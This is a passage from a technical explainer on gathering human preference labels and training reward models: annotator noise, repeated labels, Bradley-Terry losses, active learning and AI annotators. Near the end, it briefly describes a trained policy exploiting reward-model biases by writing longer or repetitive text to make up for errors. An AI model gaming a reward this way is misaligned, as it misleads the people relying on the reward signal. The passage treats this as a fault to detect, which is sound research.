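The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If annotators are wavering, more votes help. If they fall into stable camps, the system may need to treat different users differently. If they have no preference, the team can record a tie or ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could choose correctly among these responses. With forced choices alone, it did little better than chance. Adding repeated comparisons allowed it to identify stable camps, and adding an abstain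 option instead allowed it to identify missing preferences. It reliably identified all three causes only when both were added.

These tests used synthetic data built to match the theory, with 512 forced-choice labels on every comparison. No team could afford that, but the formula also holds for averages over many comparisons. A team could take 500 comparisons and ask the first annotator to judge each one again and a second annotator to judge it once. At $1 per label this costs $1,000, and in the example above it would measure the 25-point difference to within about five points. It would show how much of the overall disagreement is stable, but not which comparisons are divisive.

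The method assumes that annotators don't remember their first answer. If they do, they will look more consistent than they are, and the estimate of stable disagreement will be too high. The second showing should therefore come some time later, preferably with the responses in the opposite order. Annotators may also abstain to avoid a difficult judgement even when they have a preference. Stable disagreement may come from a group of annotators misreading the same instruction rather than from different values.

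Three votes from different people are a poor way to find divisive comparisons. If opinion is split 50–50, three votes will still be unanimous 25% of the time. If it is split 90–10, they will be divided 27% of the time. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used about 3,100 pairs of sentences, each with 100 labels from annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on different numbers of labels per item and measured how far each closed the gap between training on the majority label alone and training on all 100 labels. Three labels closed 81% of the gap in predicting how opinion was divided, but only 51% of the gap in recognising which items were divisive. Closing 89% of the second gap took 20 labels. The exact numbers may differ for preferences, and Kohli kept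 the items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to spend money on extra labels or on new items.

### Finding types of people

A team may also want to know what kinds of annotators it has. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that a team can't learn this from one forced choice per person, even with an unlimited number of people.

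Their proof uses two equal groups with opposite tastes. Suppose half of people like long responses and the other half like short ones just as strongly. The votes then split 50–50 whatever the lengths of the two responses, as they would if nobody cared about length.

Offering three responses instead of two reveals opposing preferences that choices between two would hide. Take a short, a medium and a long answer, and suppose that each step up in length adds 2 to the score for half of people and subtracts 2 for the other half. Under Bradley-Terry extended to three options, about 44% of people choose the long answer, 44% the short one and only 12% the medium one, which is hardly anyone's favourite. If nobody cared about length, each answer would be chosen a third of the time.

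The general theorem covers any mixture of tastes, not just two groups. It assumes that each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and formality. It also assumes that the responses vary enough in those features and are chosen without regard to the tastes of the people who see them. Real reward models don't use a short list of known features, so the theorem gives a reason to try three-way choices but doesn't guarantee that they will work.

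In a test with simulated people, three-way choices helped less than the theory might suggest. Chidambaram and colleagues created three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated person made one choice. Their method trains a separate model for each type it finds. For the two opposite types, these models predicted 58% of preferences when trained on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% when trained on two-way choices. For the third type, three-way choices gave a slightly worse result, 63% compared with 65%. Models given the true types and more data predicted 71% to 77%.

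Two-way comparisons can also reveal types of annotator if each person makes enough of them. Someone who chooses the longer response in 18 of 20 varied comparisons probably likes long answers. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, so this is practical for a few broad tastes but not for everything a large reward model might represent. Annotators often judge hundreds of comparisons, so a team should record who gave each label. This adds almost nothing to the cost of labeling, and anonymous labels can't be grouped by person.

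### Checking annotators for less

Repeated labels also help a team catch inattentive annotators, but there are cheaper ways to do that than repeating the whole dataset. One is to have an expert check a sample of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how large that sample would have to be. Like Cai and Li, they assumed that annotators judge some comparisons carefully and answer the rest at random. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people preferred each response. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so it may make as much sense to pay the expert to do the labelling.

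It is hard to detect careless annotators by checking their labels against an expert's, because careful people often disagree. If 70% of people prefer the same response in each comparison, a fully careful annotator agrees with a careful expert on 58% of comparisons ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. Telling these two annotators apart takes nearly 4,000 checked labels.

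Showing an annotator some comparisons twice avoids the problem, because the annotator's taste doesn't have to match the expert's. If a fully careful annotator gives the same answer on 90% of the repeats, one who is careful 80% of the time will do so on 82%. Fewer than 100 repeats are enough to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues found this method better than expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when most of the comparisons were close.

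An annotator can be perfectly consistent without reading the responses, by always clicking on the left or always picking the longer one. Swapping the order when the pair is shown again catches left-clicking but not choosing by length.

Test questions with known answers can catch both, if some of the right answers are short. They need answers that nearly everyone would accept, and they need to look like ordinary comparisons so that annotators don't recognise them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai et al., 2025) suggests using an existing reward model to pick the comparisons it is most certain about, then having experts check them. In most of the six datasets examined, the reward model's choice matched the human label on over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. Without the expert check, a reward model that favours long answers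 would pass this bias on to the test, and the team would reject annotators for not sharing it.

They tried such questions on 90 annotators and compared them with common survey checks, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the test questions right were more accurate on the ordinary comparisons than those who missed at least one, and the difference was larger with the realistic questions than with the survey checks. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because annotators can learn to recognise them if there are too few.

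The results of these checks can also determine pay. If a bonus depends on passing a threshold, annotators have a reason to do just enough to pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* reports that a bonus that rises steadily with measured consistency approaches the ideal arrangement faster than a threshold bonus as the number of checks grows. But paying for consistency alone would also reward someone who always picks the longer answer, so the bonus should also depend on performance on test questions.

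### When to pay for repeats

If a language model writes the prompts and responses, one label per comparison is usually the best use of the money. As comparisons become more expensive to prepare, buying a second label for each becomes worthwhile, as does buying a third when the first two disagree. By the signal measure used earlier, this pays once preparing a comparison costs more than about half the price of a label if annotators are right 75% of the time, about the price of one label if they are right 84% of the time, and about twice the price if they are right 90% of the time. These thresholds are too low if annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

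Whatever the fixed cost, a team should have a few hundred comparisons labeled again, by both the same annotators and different ones, and let annotators abstain. It should also buy several labels for each test comparison, because disagreement between annotators limits how accurate any reward model can be on the test set. If annotators contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict each other, and seldom abstain, extra votes on the training data will remove some of the noise. If most of the disagreement is stable, extra votes only measure the size of the majority more precisely, and the money is better spent on finding out who prefers what.

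## Training a neural reward model on sparse comparisons

Most preference datasets compare each response only once, which is too little to estimate a separate score for each one. A reward model instead computes the score from the text, so it can learn what better responses tend to have in common. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025; the conference version of their 2024 paper) compares this to how sports analysts may estimate a new team's strength from its line-up or funding before it has played.

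### How comparisons share information

The simplest reward model computes a weighted sum of measurable features, such as length or the number of factual errors. Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the features of the two responses and $w$ for the weights. The log-odds of choosing A are then

$$w \cdot x_A - w \cdot x_B = w \cdot (x_A - x_B)$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the differences between responses. Statisticians have fitted Bradley-Terry models this way since the 1970s.

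Suppose the only feature is the number of factual errors, and one response in every pair has exactly one more error than the other. If annotators choose the more accurate response 80% of the time, the log-odds are $\log 4$, or 1.39, so each error lowers the score by 1.39. Every comparison helps estimate this one weight, even though no response appears twice. The model can also score responses that nobody has judged. A response with two fewer errors than another scores 2.77 higher, so annotators should choose it 94% of the time.

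Features that both responses share, including everything about the prompt, cancel out when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, so the labels don't determine the constant added to all the scores for a given prompt.

A neural network replaces the hand-picked features with thousands that it computes from the text, and training adjusts these features along with their weights. The last step is still logistic regression on the difference between the two texts' features.

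### The network and its loss

Developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) got better reward models from the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 70B than from either its base version or a different model nearly five times as large.

For each token, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, which it normally uses to predict the next token. To turn it into a reward model, developers add a linear layer that multiplies these numbers by weights and sums them to give one score. They apply this layer at the last token, because the model reads from left to right and only the last token's numbers can reflect the whole response. Training then repeats these steps:

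1. Attach the prompt to the chosen response and, separately, to the rejected one.
2. Run the same network on both texts to get the scores $s_c$ and $s_r$.
3. Compute the loss, $-\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.
4. Average the loss over a batch of comparisons and adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce it.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to the annotator's choice, so minimising it maximises the likelihood.

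| Score gap (chosen − rejected) | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so a model with a higher loss on new comparisons does worse than one that scores all responses equally. When the model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, each further point of gap adds about 1 to the loss. A mislabelled comparison between a very good response and a very bad one therefore pushes the network strongly toward the wrong ranking.

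The loss can be written in a single line of code. Lambert says that most of the difficulty is in preparing the data and running the training across many machines. Software pads the shorter texts in a batch with blank tokens, so the score has to come from the last real token. Lambert also says that the most common practice is to train for only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

### Several pairs from one prompt

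When annotators rank nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight of the 36 resulting pairs. If a team shuffles these pairs into the rest of the data, the network trains on each response eight times in a single pass, at widely separated points. Ouyang and colleagues found that one such pass made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

They put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses, which gives each pair from a prompt with $K$ responses a weight of

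$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}$$

This weight makes a prompt with nine responses count the same as one with four, although a ranking of nine contains more information. Without it, the prompt with nine would count six times as much. Grouping the pairs also saves computation, because the network can score each of the nine responses once instead of processing two texts for each of 36 pairs.

Another option is to treat a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of nine responses, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Luce's choice rule gives the probability of each pick. With only two responses, the resulting loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

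### What the theory guarantees

Sun and colleagues proved that a network can recover the true scores, up to an added constant, even if no response appears twice. Their reward model is a small network that takes an embedding, a fixed list of numbers representing the prompt and response. They assume that the embedding contains everything relevant to quality, that quality changes smoothly with the embedding, and that training finds a network close to the best-fitting one. Under these assumptions, the predicted choice probabilities and score gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

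The proof gives no useful estimate of how many comparisons are enough, because the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly the more numbers the embedding contains. If the embedding has 2,000 numbers, the true score function has two well-behaved derivatives, and there is no limit on how lopsided the comparisons can be, halving the bound would take about $2^{1001}$ times as much data. Real reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, presumably because pretraining has already arranged the embedding so that a few directions capture most of what annotators care about.

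The proof also confirms that closely matched pairs are best for measuring the gap between two scores. An error of one percentage point in the probability of a choice shifts the gap by 0.04 for an evenly matched pair, but by about 1 when the true probability is 99%.

### Is the right order enough?

A team that only wants the best of N responses doesn't need accurate gaps between scores, because doubling or cubing every score leaves the same response on top. Sun and colleagues argue that for this use it is enough for a reward model to rank responses in the same order as the true scores, which they call "order consistency". They also prove that if annotators make fewer mistakes on pairs where one response is much better, a reward model that agrees closely enough with their labels must also agree with the true order. However, this guarantee is only better than guessing when the reward model matches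 more than 98% of the labels, and human preferences are far less predictable than that.

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss that also aims to put responses in the right order. It labels each response separately as a win or a loss and trains an ordinary classifier to predict that label from the prompt and response. The classifier's log-odds of a win serve as the score. This score measures how a response would do against a typical rival and doesn't account for how good its actual rival was, but the method works with almost any classifier, including decision trees.

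Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 12,000 training runs. They used six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. They labeled the comparisons with an existing reward model and added random errors, which were more likely when the model gave the two responses similar scores. Between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong, depending on the setting. They then used each newly trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and scored the picks with the existing reward model.

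The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models and were less affected by noisy labels, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are usually noisier than that, which seems to favour the classifiers. But these reward models were small networks or decision trees that used fixed embeddings. Developers normally train the whole language model, and the classifiers may not have the same advantage there.

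Choosing the best of N is also an easier test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle response earns the same average reward as one that alternates between the best and the worst. If the top score rises to 10, the order stays the same, but alternating now earns 5 on average while the middle response still earns 1.

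One experiment suggests this difference matters in practice. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on the share of annotators who chose each response. Both were about equally good at picking the best of N responses. In reinforcement learning, though, the policy trained with the majority-label model soon got worse, as scored by a stronger reward model. The majority-label model had larger score gaps, which may explain the decline, but the two models may also have ranked some responses differently.

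### Comparing responses to different prompts

The loss does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that mixing prompts should make labels more accurate, because the quality gaps between responses are larger on average and annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap is large. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varied as much between prompts as quality does within each prompt, the same annotators would label 72.5% of mixed pairs correctly.

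Reward models trained on pairs that mixed responses to different prompts picked better responses. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models of little use, and mixing prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, mixing prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps nearly as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so same-prompt comparisons may work poorly on ordinary data too.

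Closely matched pairs are still best for measuring the gaps between scores, but not for learning the order from a limited number of noisy labels.

The main doubt is whether people can compare responses to different prompts. The simulated annotator had a score for every response, so it could compare an explanation of a tax rule with a poem as easily as it could compare two poems. A person might not know how to answer, and would have to read two prompts instead of one. The existing reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts either, if it was trained only on same-prompt comparisons. Before buying such labels at scale, a team should check how often people agree on a few hundred of them.

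### Using the strength of a preference

The changes to the loss that help most tend to use information that a plain choice throws away. If annotators say how much better a response is, the simplest way to use the answer is a margin. Meta trained the Llama 2 reward models with the loss

$$-\log \sigma(s_c - s_r - m)$$

where $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 3 for "much better", a score gap of 3 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training keeps widening the gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements as the amount of training data grew.

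Other evidence for margins is mixed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tested them with a 7-billion-parameter model on role-play conversations. A margin raised the overall score from 63.5 to 64.2, and from 66.3 to 67.9 when the training data also included general conversations. Wang and colleagues found no overall gain from a margin when training a 70-billion-parameter reward model directly from a language model.

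They got better results by multiplying the ordinary loss by $m$ instead, which is like including a "much better" comparison three times. The scaled loss doesn't require any particular gap between the scores, but it makes the gap depend on how strongly annotators prefer a response as well as how many prefer it. Suppose 75% of annotators find A much better and 25% find B slightly better. The ordinary loss leads to odds of three to one and a gap of 1.10. The scaled loss weighs $3 \times 75$ against $1 \times 25$, which gives odds of nine to one and a gap of 2.20.

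### Ratings against comparisons

Another approach is to have annotators rate each response separately and train the network to predict the rating. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Earlier tests couldn't show whether this works better than Bradley-Terry, because the two kinds of label came from different datasets.

Wang and colleagues had both ratings and preference comparisons for the same HelpSteer2 prompts and responses. Annotators had rated each response for helpfulness, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 4, and had also said which response in each pair they preferred and by how much. Filtering left 7,118 comparisons. The table gives RewardBench accuracy, first for reward models trained directly from a language model and then for Bradley-Terry models whose training started from the finished ratings model.

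| Loss | Started from a language model | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry scaled by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The model trained on ratings and the best Bradley-Terry model trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points, too little to favour either. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss did worse, but it did not use the annotators' answers about how strong each preference was. Training on both ratings and comparisons gave the best result, but only with the scaled loss.

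Ratings and preferences contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time. The test may understate the difference, because annotators rated both responses before comparing them and may have tried to make their preferences match their ratings. Wang and colleagues also report that Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences converted from ratings performed poorly in early experiments.

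The choice may depend more on how a team plans to use the scores. The ratings model usually gives scores between 0 and 4, and 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, so a team can discard all training examples below a certain score. The scores from Wang and colleagues' final Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and they are meaningful only when compared with other scores for the same prompt.

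### Ties and rankings of strength

Ties are usually the first thing to go. Wang and colleagues left out the 22% of comparisons whose averaged preference rounded to zero, because such labels might add noise. A team that wants to keep ties can count each one as half a win for each response, which makes the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(s_A - s_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so minimizing it pulls the scores together. Davidson's model, described in the Bradley-Terry section, also pulls them together, but it gives ties a separate probability. Neither method is common for reward models. *ResponseRank* also discards ties, but suggests using them in future as a sign of a small preference.

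*ResponseRank* introduces a loss for signs of strength that are too rough to use as margins. A quick answer may suggest a strong preference, for example, but some annotators are quicker than others. The method therefore uses only the order of the signals within a group, such as one annotator's comparisons, and trains the network to put the score gaps in the same order. For a strong preference with gap $g_1$ and a weak one with gap $g_2$, the training maximises

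$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1} + e^{g_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2} + 1}$$

If $g_1$ is 2 and $g_2$ is 1, this equals 0.49. If $g_1$ is 1 and $g_2$ is 2, it falls to 0.22, even though the network still gets both choices right. With only one comparison in the group, the loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

On MultiPref, the most useful signal was agreement among the four annotators. Using it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer comparisons. Annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent writing justifications.

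Measuring agreement took four labels per comparison, while the Bradley-Terry model used one, so the 30% saving doesn't make the method cheaper. The method is a good way to use repeated labels that a team already has.

### Scores with a spread

All these losses still give each response a single number. A response that everyone finds mediocre and one that people either love or hate can end up with the same score. Some researchers therefore have the network predict two numbers, an average score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. With normally distributed errors, as in Thurstone's model, the probability of choosing A is

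$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Fang and colleagues show that comparisons can't determine both numbers, because multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A 60–40 split could come from a gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or from a gap of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by fixing the size of the errors in advance. When Fang and colleagues trained a network to predict both numbers from comparisons alone, the two predictions were strongly correlated, and the reward model was about as accurate as an ordinary one.

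The remedy is to ask two questions about each response on its own: whether it clears a low bar, $\tau_1$, and whether it clears a high bar, $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which the cumulative normal distribution equals the two probabilities of a yes. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. A response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A response that clears them 69% and 31% of the time also has an average of 0, but its standard deviation is 2. Labelers don't have to answer these questions many times for the same response, because the network again shares information between responses.

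Fang and colleagues took the answers from an existing reward model or from a DeepSeek model acting as judge. They trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model this way on MultiPref, and these scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, compared with 72% for Bradley-Terry. On a second benchmark, two of the three did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry. Some of the improvement may come from the extra labels, which a stronger model supplied. The standard deviations may also reflect that model's tendencies more than disagreement between people.

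*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* goes further and predicts a full distribution over ratings. It asks a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and uses the probability the model gives each digit, so the model needs no extra layer. Training maximises the probability that the chosen response's rating is higher than the rejected one's. If the chosen response is equally likely to get 6 or 8, and the rejected one 5 or 7, this probability is 75%. The final score is the average rating, which in this example is 7 for the chosen response and 6 for the rejected one.

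Replacing this loss with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. In the role-play test, the new loss scored 68.1, against 67.9 for Bradley-Terry with a margin. Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses raised the score to 70.2, so in this test too, the extra information helped more than the new loss.

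### How faults show in training

A network with billions of parameters can memorise a few thousand comparisons. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training data but starts to rise on held-back comparisons. The problem may not show up in accuracy. Suppose a reward model gets 70% of the held-back comparisons right. If the two scores in every comparison differ by 1, its average loss is 0.61. If they differ by 4, its accuracy is still 70%, but its average loss is 1.22, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every response the same score.

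The right number of passes depends partly on what a team measures. In *ResponseRank*, Bradley-Terry models predicted MultiPref's own labels best after two passes, but a third pass improved their results on RewardBench 2. Most of that gain came from test questions about whether a response stays on topic. In the third pass, the models seem to have learned something general about relevance while also overfitting to MultiPref.

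Training with the Bradley-Terry loss can also make the scores grow without limit. Once the network has every training comparison in the right order, doubling all the scores lowers the loss. For example, doubling a gap from 2 to 4 cuts its loss from 0.13 to 0.02. A team should track the average size of the gaps as well as accuracy. If the gaps keep growing while accuracy on the held-back comparisons stays level, it can stop training earlier or add a small penalty on the squares of the scores. Where there are repeated labels, training on vote shares also helps, because a 3–1 vote has a best-fitting gap of 1.10, while a single winner has no finite best-fitting gap.

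Drift in the overall level of the scores is less serious. Some reinforcement learning methods compare each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt, so a constant added to all of them cancels out. The drift does matter if the team compares scores across prompts.

Scores that rise with response length are harder to diagnose, because annotators often prefer longer responses for good reasons. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy with their best reward model, the policy's average response grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also rose, from 38% to 58%, so the extra text probably wasn't all padding.

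A more direct check is to compare the reward model with its annotators on held-out comparisons. If annotators chose the longer response 60% of the time and the reward model scores it higher 75% of the time, the model is relying on length more than the annotators did. The team can also add a few sentences to a response that repeat what it already says. If the score rises, a policy trained on that score will probably learn to repeat itself.

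## Choosing what to label next, and what to leave to AI annotators

A team with a working reward model can use it to get more from the rest of the labelling budget. The model's scores help the team pick the comparisons whose labels would improve the model most. The team can also give some comparisons to an AI annotator and keep its human annotators for the ones where their judgement matters.

### Pairs with nearly equal scores

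Under Bradley-Terry, the information in a label is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one item in the pair beats the other. This is greatest when $p$ is 50%, so the usual rule in active learning, which uses a model to help choose its own training data, is to label the pairs with the closest scores.

But a reward model can score two responses equally either because it lacks relevant training data or because people are evenly split between them. Suppose one of two answers to a legal question relies on a repealed law. Nearly every lawyer would reject that answer, but the model was trained on no similar comparisons and gives both answers the same score. Another pair consists of a formal birthday message and a friendly one, and the model was trained on many similar comparisons in which people split evenly. In both pairs, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, but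 only a label on the legal answers would improve it.

To tell these cases apart, a team has to subtract the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the true scores. Let $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, about a choice with probability $p$. The expected information from one label is then

$$H(\text{average } p) - \text{average of } H(p)$$

where the averages cover all the values of $p$ that are plausible given the labels so far. For the legal answers, suppose that $p$ could equally well be 90% or 10%. The average is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits. For the birthday messages, $p$ is known to be 50%, so both terms are 1 and the label is worth nothing.

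An ordinary reward model gives one score per response, with no range of plausible values, so a team can't calculate the second term from it. One solution is to train several reward models on different samples of the labels and see where their predictions differ.

Collecting a second label is a weaker check. Suppose that people split 90–10 on half of the close pairs, as they did on the legal answers, and that the other half are true toss-ups. Two annotators will agree on 82% of the first kind and 50% of the second. If the team keeps only the pairs on which they agree, the share with a clear preference rises from 50% to only 62%, and the team needs twice as many labels. Letting annotators abstain requires no extra labels and may remove more of the toss-ups.

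### Tests of selection rules

An early experiment with language models supported labelling close pairs. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization. They generated eight responses to each prompt and labelled only the pair with the closest implicit scores. Labelling a random pair worked less well, and labelling the pair with the largest gap worked worst. In a related test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to 15,000 others lowered the model's win rate.

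However, the labels in this experiment came from a reward model, not from annotators who might be unable to tell two responses apart. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who made more mistakes on close pairs, and found that pairing the two middle-ranked responses to a prompt often produced reward models of little use. Close pairs seem to be a good choice if the labels are reliable, but risky otherwise.

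Later simulations used fixed lists of items, each with its own score. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, gave 100 items hidden values and simulated noisy judgements, including ties. They measured how closely each method's estimates matched the hidden values. The standard method compared random pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model.

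The best method on small and medium budgets was Swiss InfoGain, which adapts the Swiss tournament, a chess format in which players meet opponents with similar results. The first round is random. In later rounds, the method pairs items for which $p(1-p)$ is high, and it stops when no informative pairs remain. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it, or about three and a half for every possible pair.

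The choice of pairs seems to explain most of this advantage. With about 550 comparisons, Elo ratings based on random pairs were less accurate than Bradley-Terry scores, but Elo ratings based on Swiss pairings were more accurate.

A team training a reward model shouldn't expect a sevenfold saving. With 2,500 comparisons, each of the 100 items appears about 50 times, whereas most responses in preference data appear once. The team also has to wait for each round's results before the method can choose the next pairs, so ten rounds take ten weeks if a supplier delivers labels weekly. With random pairs, the team can prepare them in advance.

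Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos define information gain by subtracting the remaining uncertainty, but their approximation omits that term. Their method therefore can't distinguish a pair about which little is known from a pair known to be evenly matched.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, by Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), shows how noisier judgements affect such rules. Their model, designed for marking schoolwork, keeps a range of plausible values for each item's score. They tested it on synthetic problems with 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 comparisons per item.

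At low and moderate noise, choosing the pair with the most uncertain result gave the best rankings. At the highest noise level, a different rule did better. It aims to increase

$$1 - \frac{\text{average variance of each score's plausible values}}{\text{variance of the estimated scores}}$$

This number is close to 1 when the items' scores are far apart relative to the uncertainty in each score. For every possible pair, the rule calculates how much each result would raise the number, weights the two results by their probabilities, and picks the pair with the largest expected gain. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise the simpler rule keeps choosing pairs that look uncertain only because the judgements are unreliable.

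Their highest noise level is realistic for human preferences. Given the spread of the items and the size of the errors, a judge would pick the better of two random items about 81% of the time, compared with 90% at the moderate level. By the rough estimates in the section on repeated labels, InstructGPT's contractors were right about 84% of the time and Anthropic's crowd workers about 75%. Ordinary preference labels may therefore already be noisy enough that choosing the most uncertain pair is no longer the best rule.

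Choosing some pairs at random is also sensible. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, always choosing the most uncertain pair covered only 49% of the possible pairs. Choosing a fifth of the pairs at random raised coverage to 72% and hardly affected the final ranking. Random pairs are also useful for evaluation, because pairs chosen for their uncertainty aren't typical. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite Bramley's warning that choosing pairs adaptively makes a ranking look more reliable than it is.

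### How an AI annotator judges a pair

An AI annotator is a language model prompted to choose between two responses. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that contains a task description, the principles the customer wants the annotator to apply, and a few labelled examples, which may include step-by-step reasoning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives its AI annotators almost the same guidelines as its human ones, along with up to eight comparisons that people have already labelled, chosen for their similarity to the new comparison.

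Like people, language models can favour whichever response comes first. Liu and colleagues randomised the order, as teams do for human annotators, but that leaves individual labels biased. Asking the model twice, with the order swapped the second time, removes more of the bias.

For example, suppose B is better by a score gap of 0.5, and appearing first adds 1 to a response's log-odds of being picked. The judge picks A 62% of the time when A is first and 18% of the time when B is first. The average is 40%, close to an unbiased judge's 38%. If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging the log-odds instead gives the unbiased figure exactly. If the team has only the two verdicts and they conflict, it can record a tie or pass the comparison to a person.

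AI annotators do better on some kinds of comparison than others. Liu and colleagues had different annotators relabel comparisons that people had already checked carefully, and measured how often the new labels matched.

| Annotator | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
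| AI with human guidance and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People outperform unguided AI by 6 percentage points on objective comparisons and by 13 on subjective ones. This suggests giving AI annotators questions about facts, mathematics and code first, and leaving questions of tone and taste to people. The figures for guided AI probably overstate how well it does, because the people who made the reference labels had used AI tools and AI-written guidelines.

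### Errors that more AI labels don't remove

An AI annotator's mistakes are partly random and partly systematic, and asking the same question again removes only the random part. If a model chooses the worse of two responses 70% of the time, taking the majority of 31 votes will select that response about 99% of the time.

Labelling more comparisons doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. Suppose each factual error lowers a response's score by 1.39 for both people and an AI annotator, but the AI annotator also adds 0.5 for every extra 100 words. A reward model trained on the AI annotator's labels will learn both effects. If the responses in each pair differ by about 100 words, 1,000 labels will put the value of an extra 100 words at 0.5, give or take about 0.07. With 100,000 labels the margin shrinks to 0.007, but the estimate is still 0.5 when it should be zero.

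If a response has one more error than its rival and is 300 words longer, people would choose it 20% of the time. But the reward model scores it $1.5 - 1.39 = 0.11$ higher, which means a 53% chance of winning. A policy trained on these scores can make up for errors by writing more.

Human annotators also have biases, such as favoring longer and more confident answers. But they differ from one another more than repeated answers from one model do, so pooling many people's labels cancels out some of their individual biases. Pooling several AI models should help in the same way if they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues combined repeated votes from several models, but filtering data with AI annotators alone raised their reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Newer annotators may do better, since the study used models from 2024 and 2025 and the researchers couldn't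 afford to use the strongest reasoning models on a large scale.

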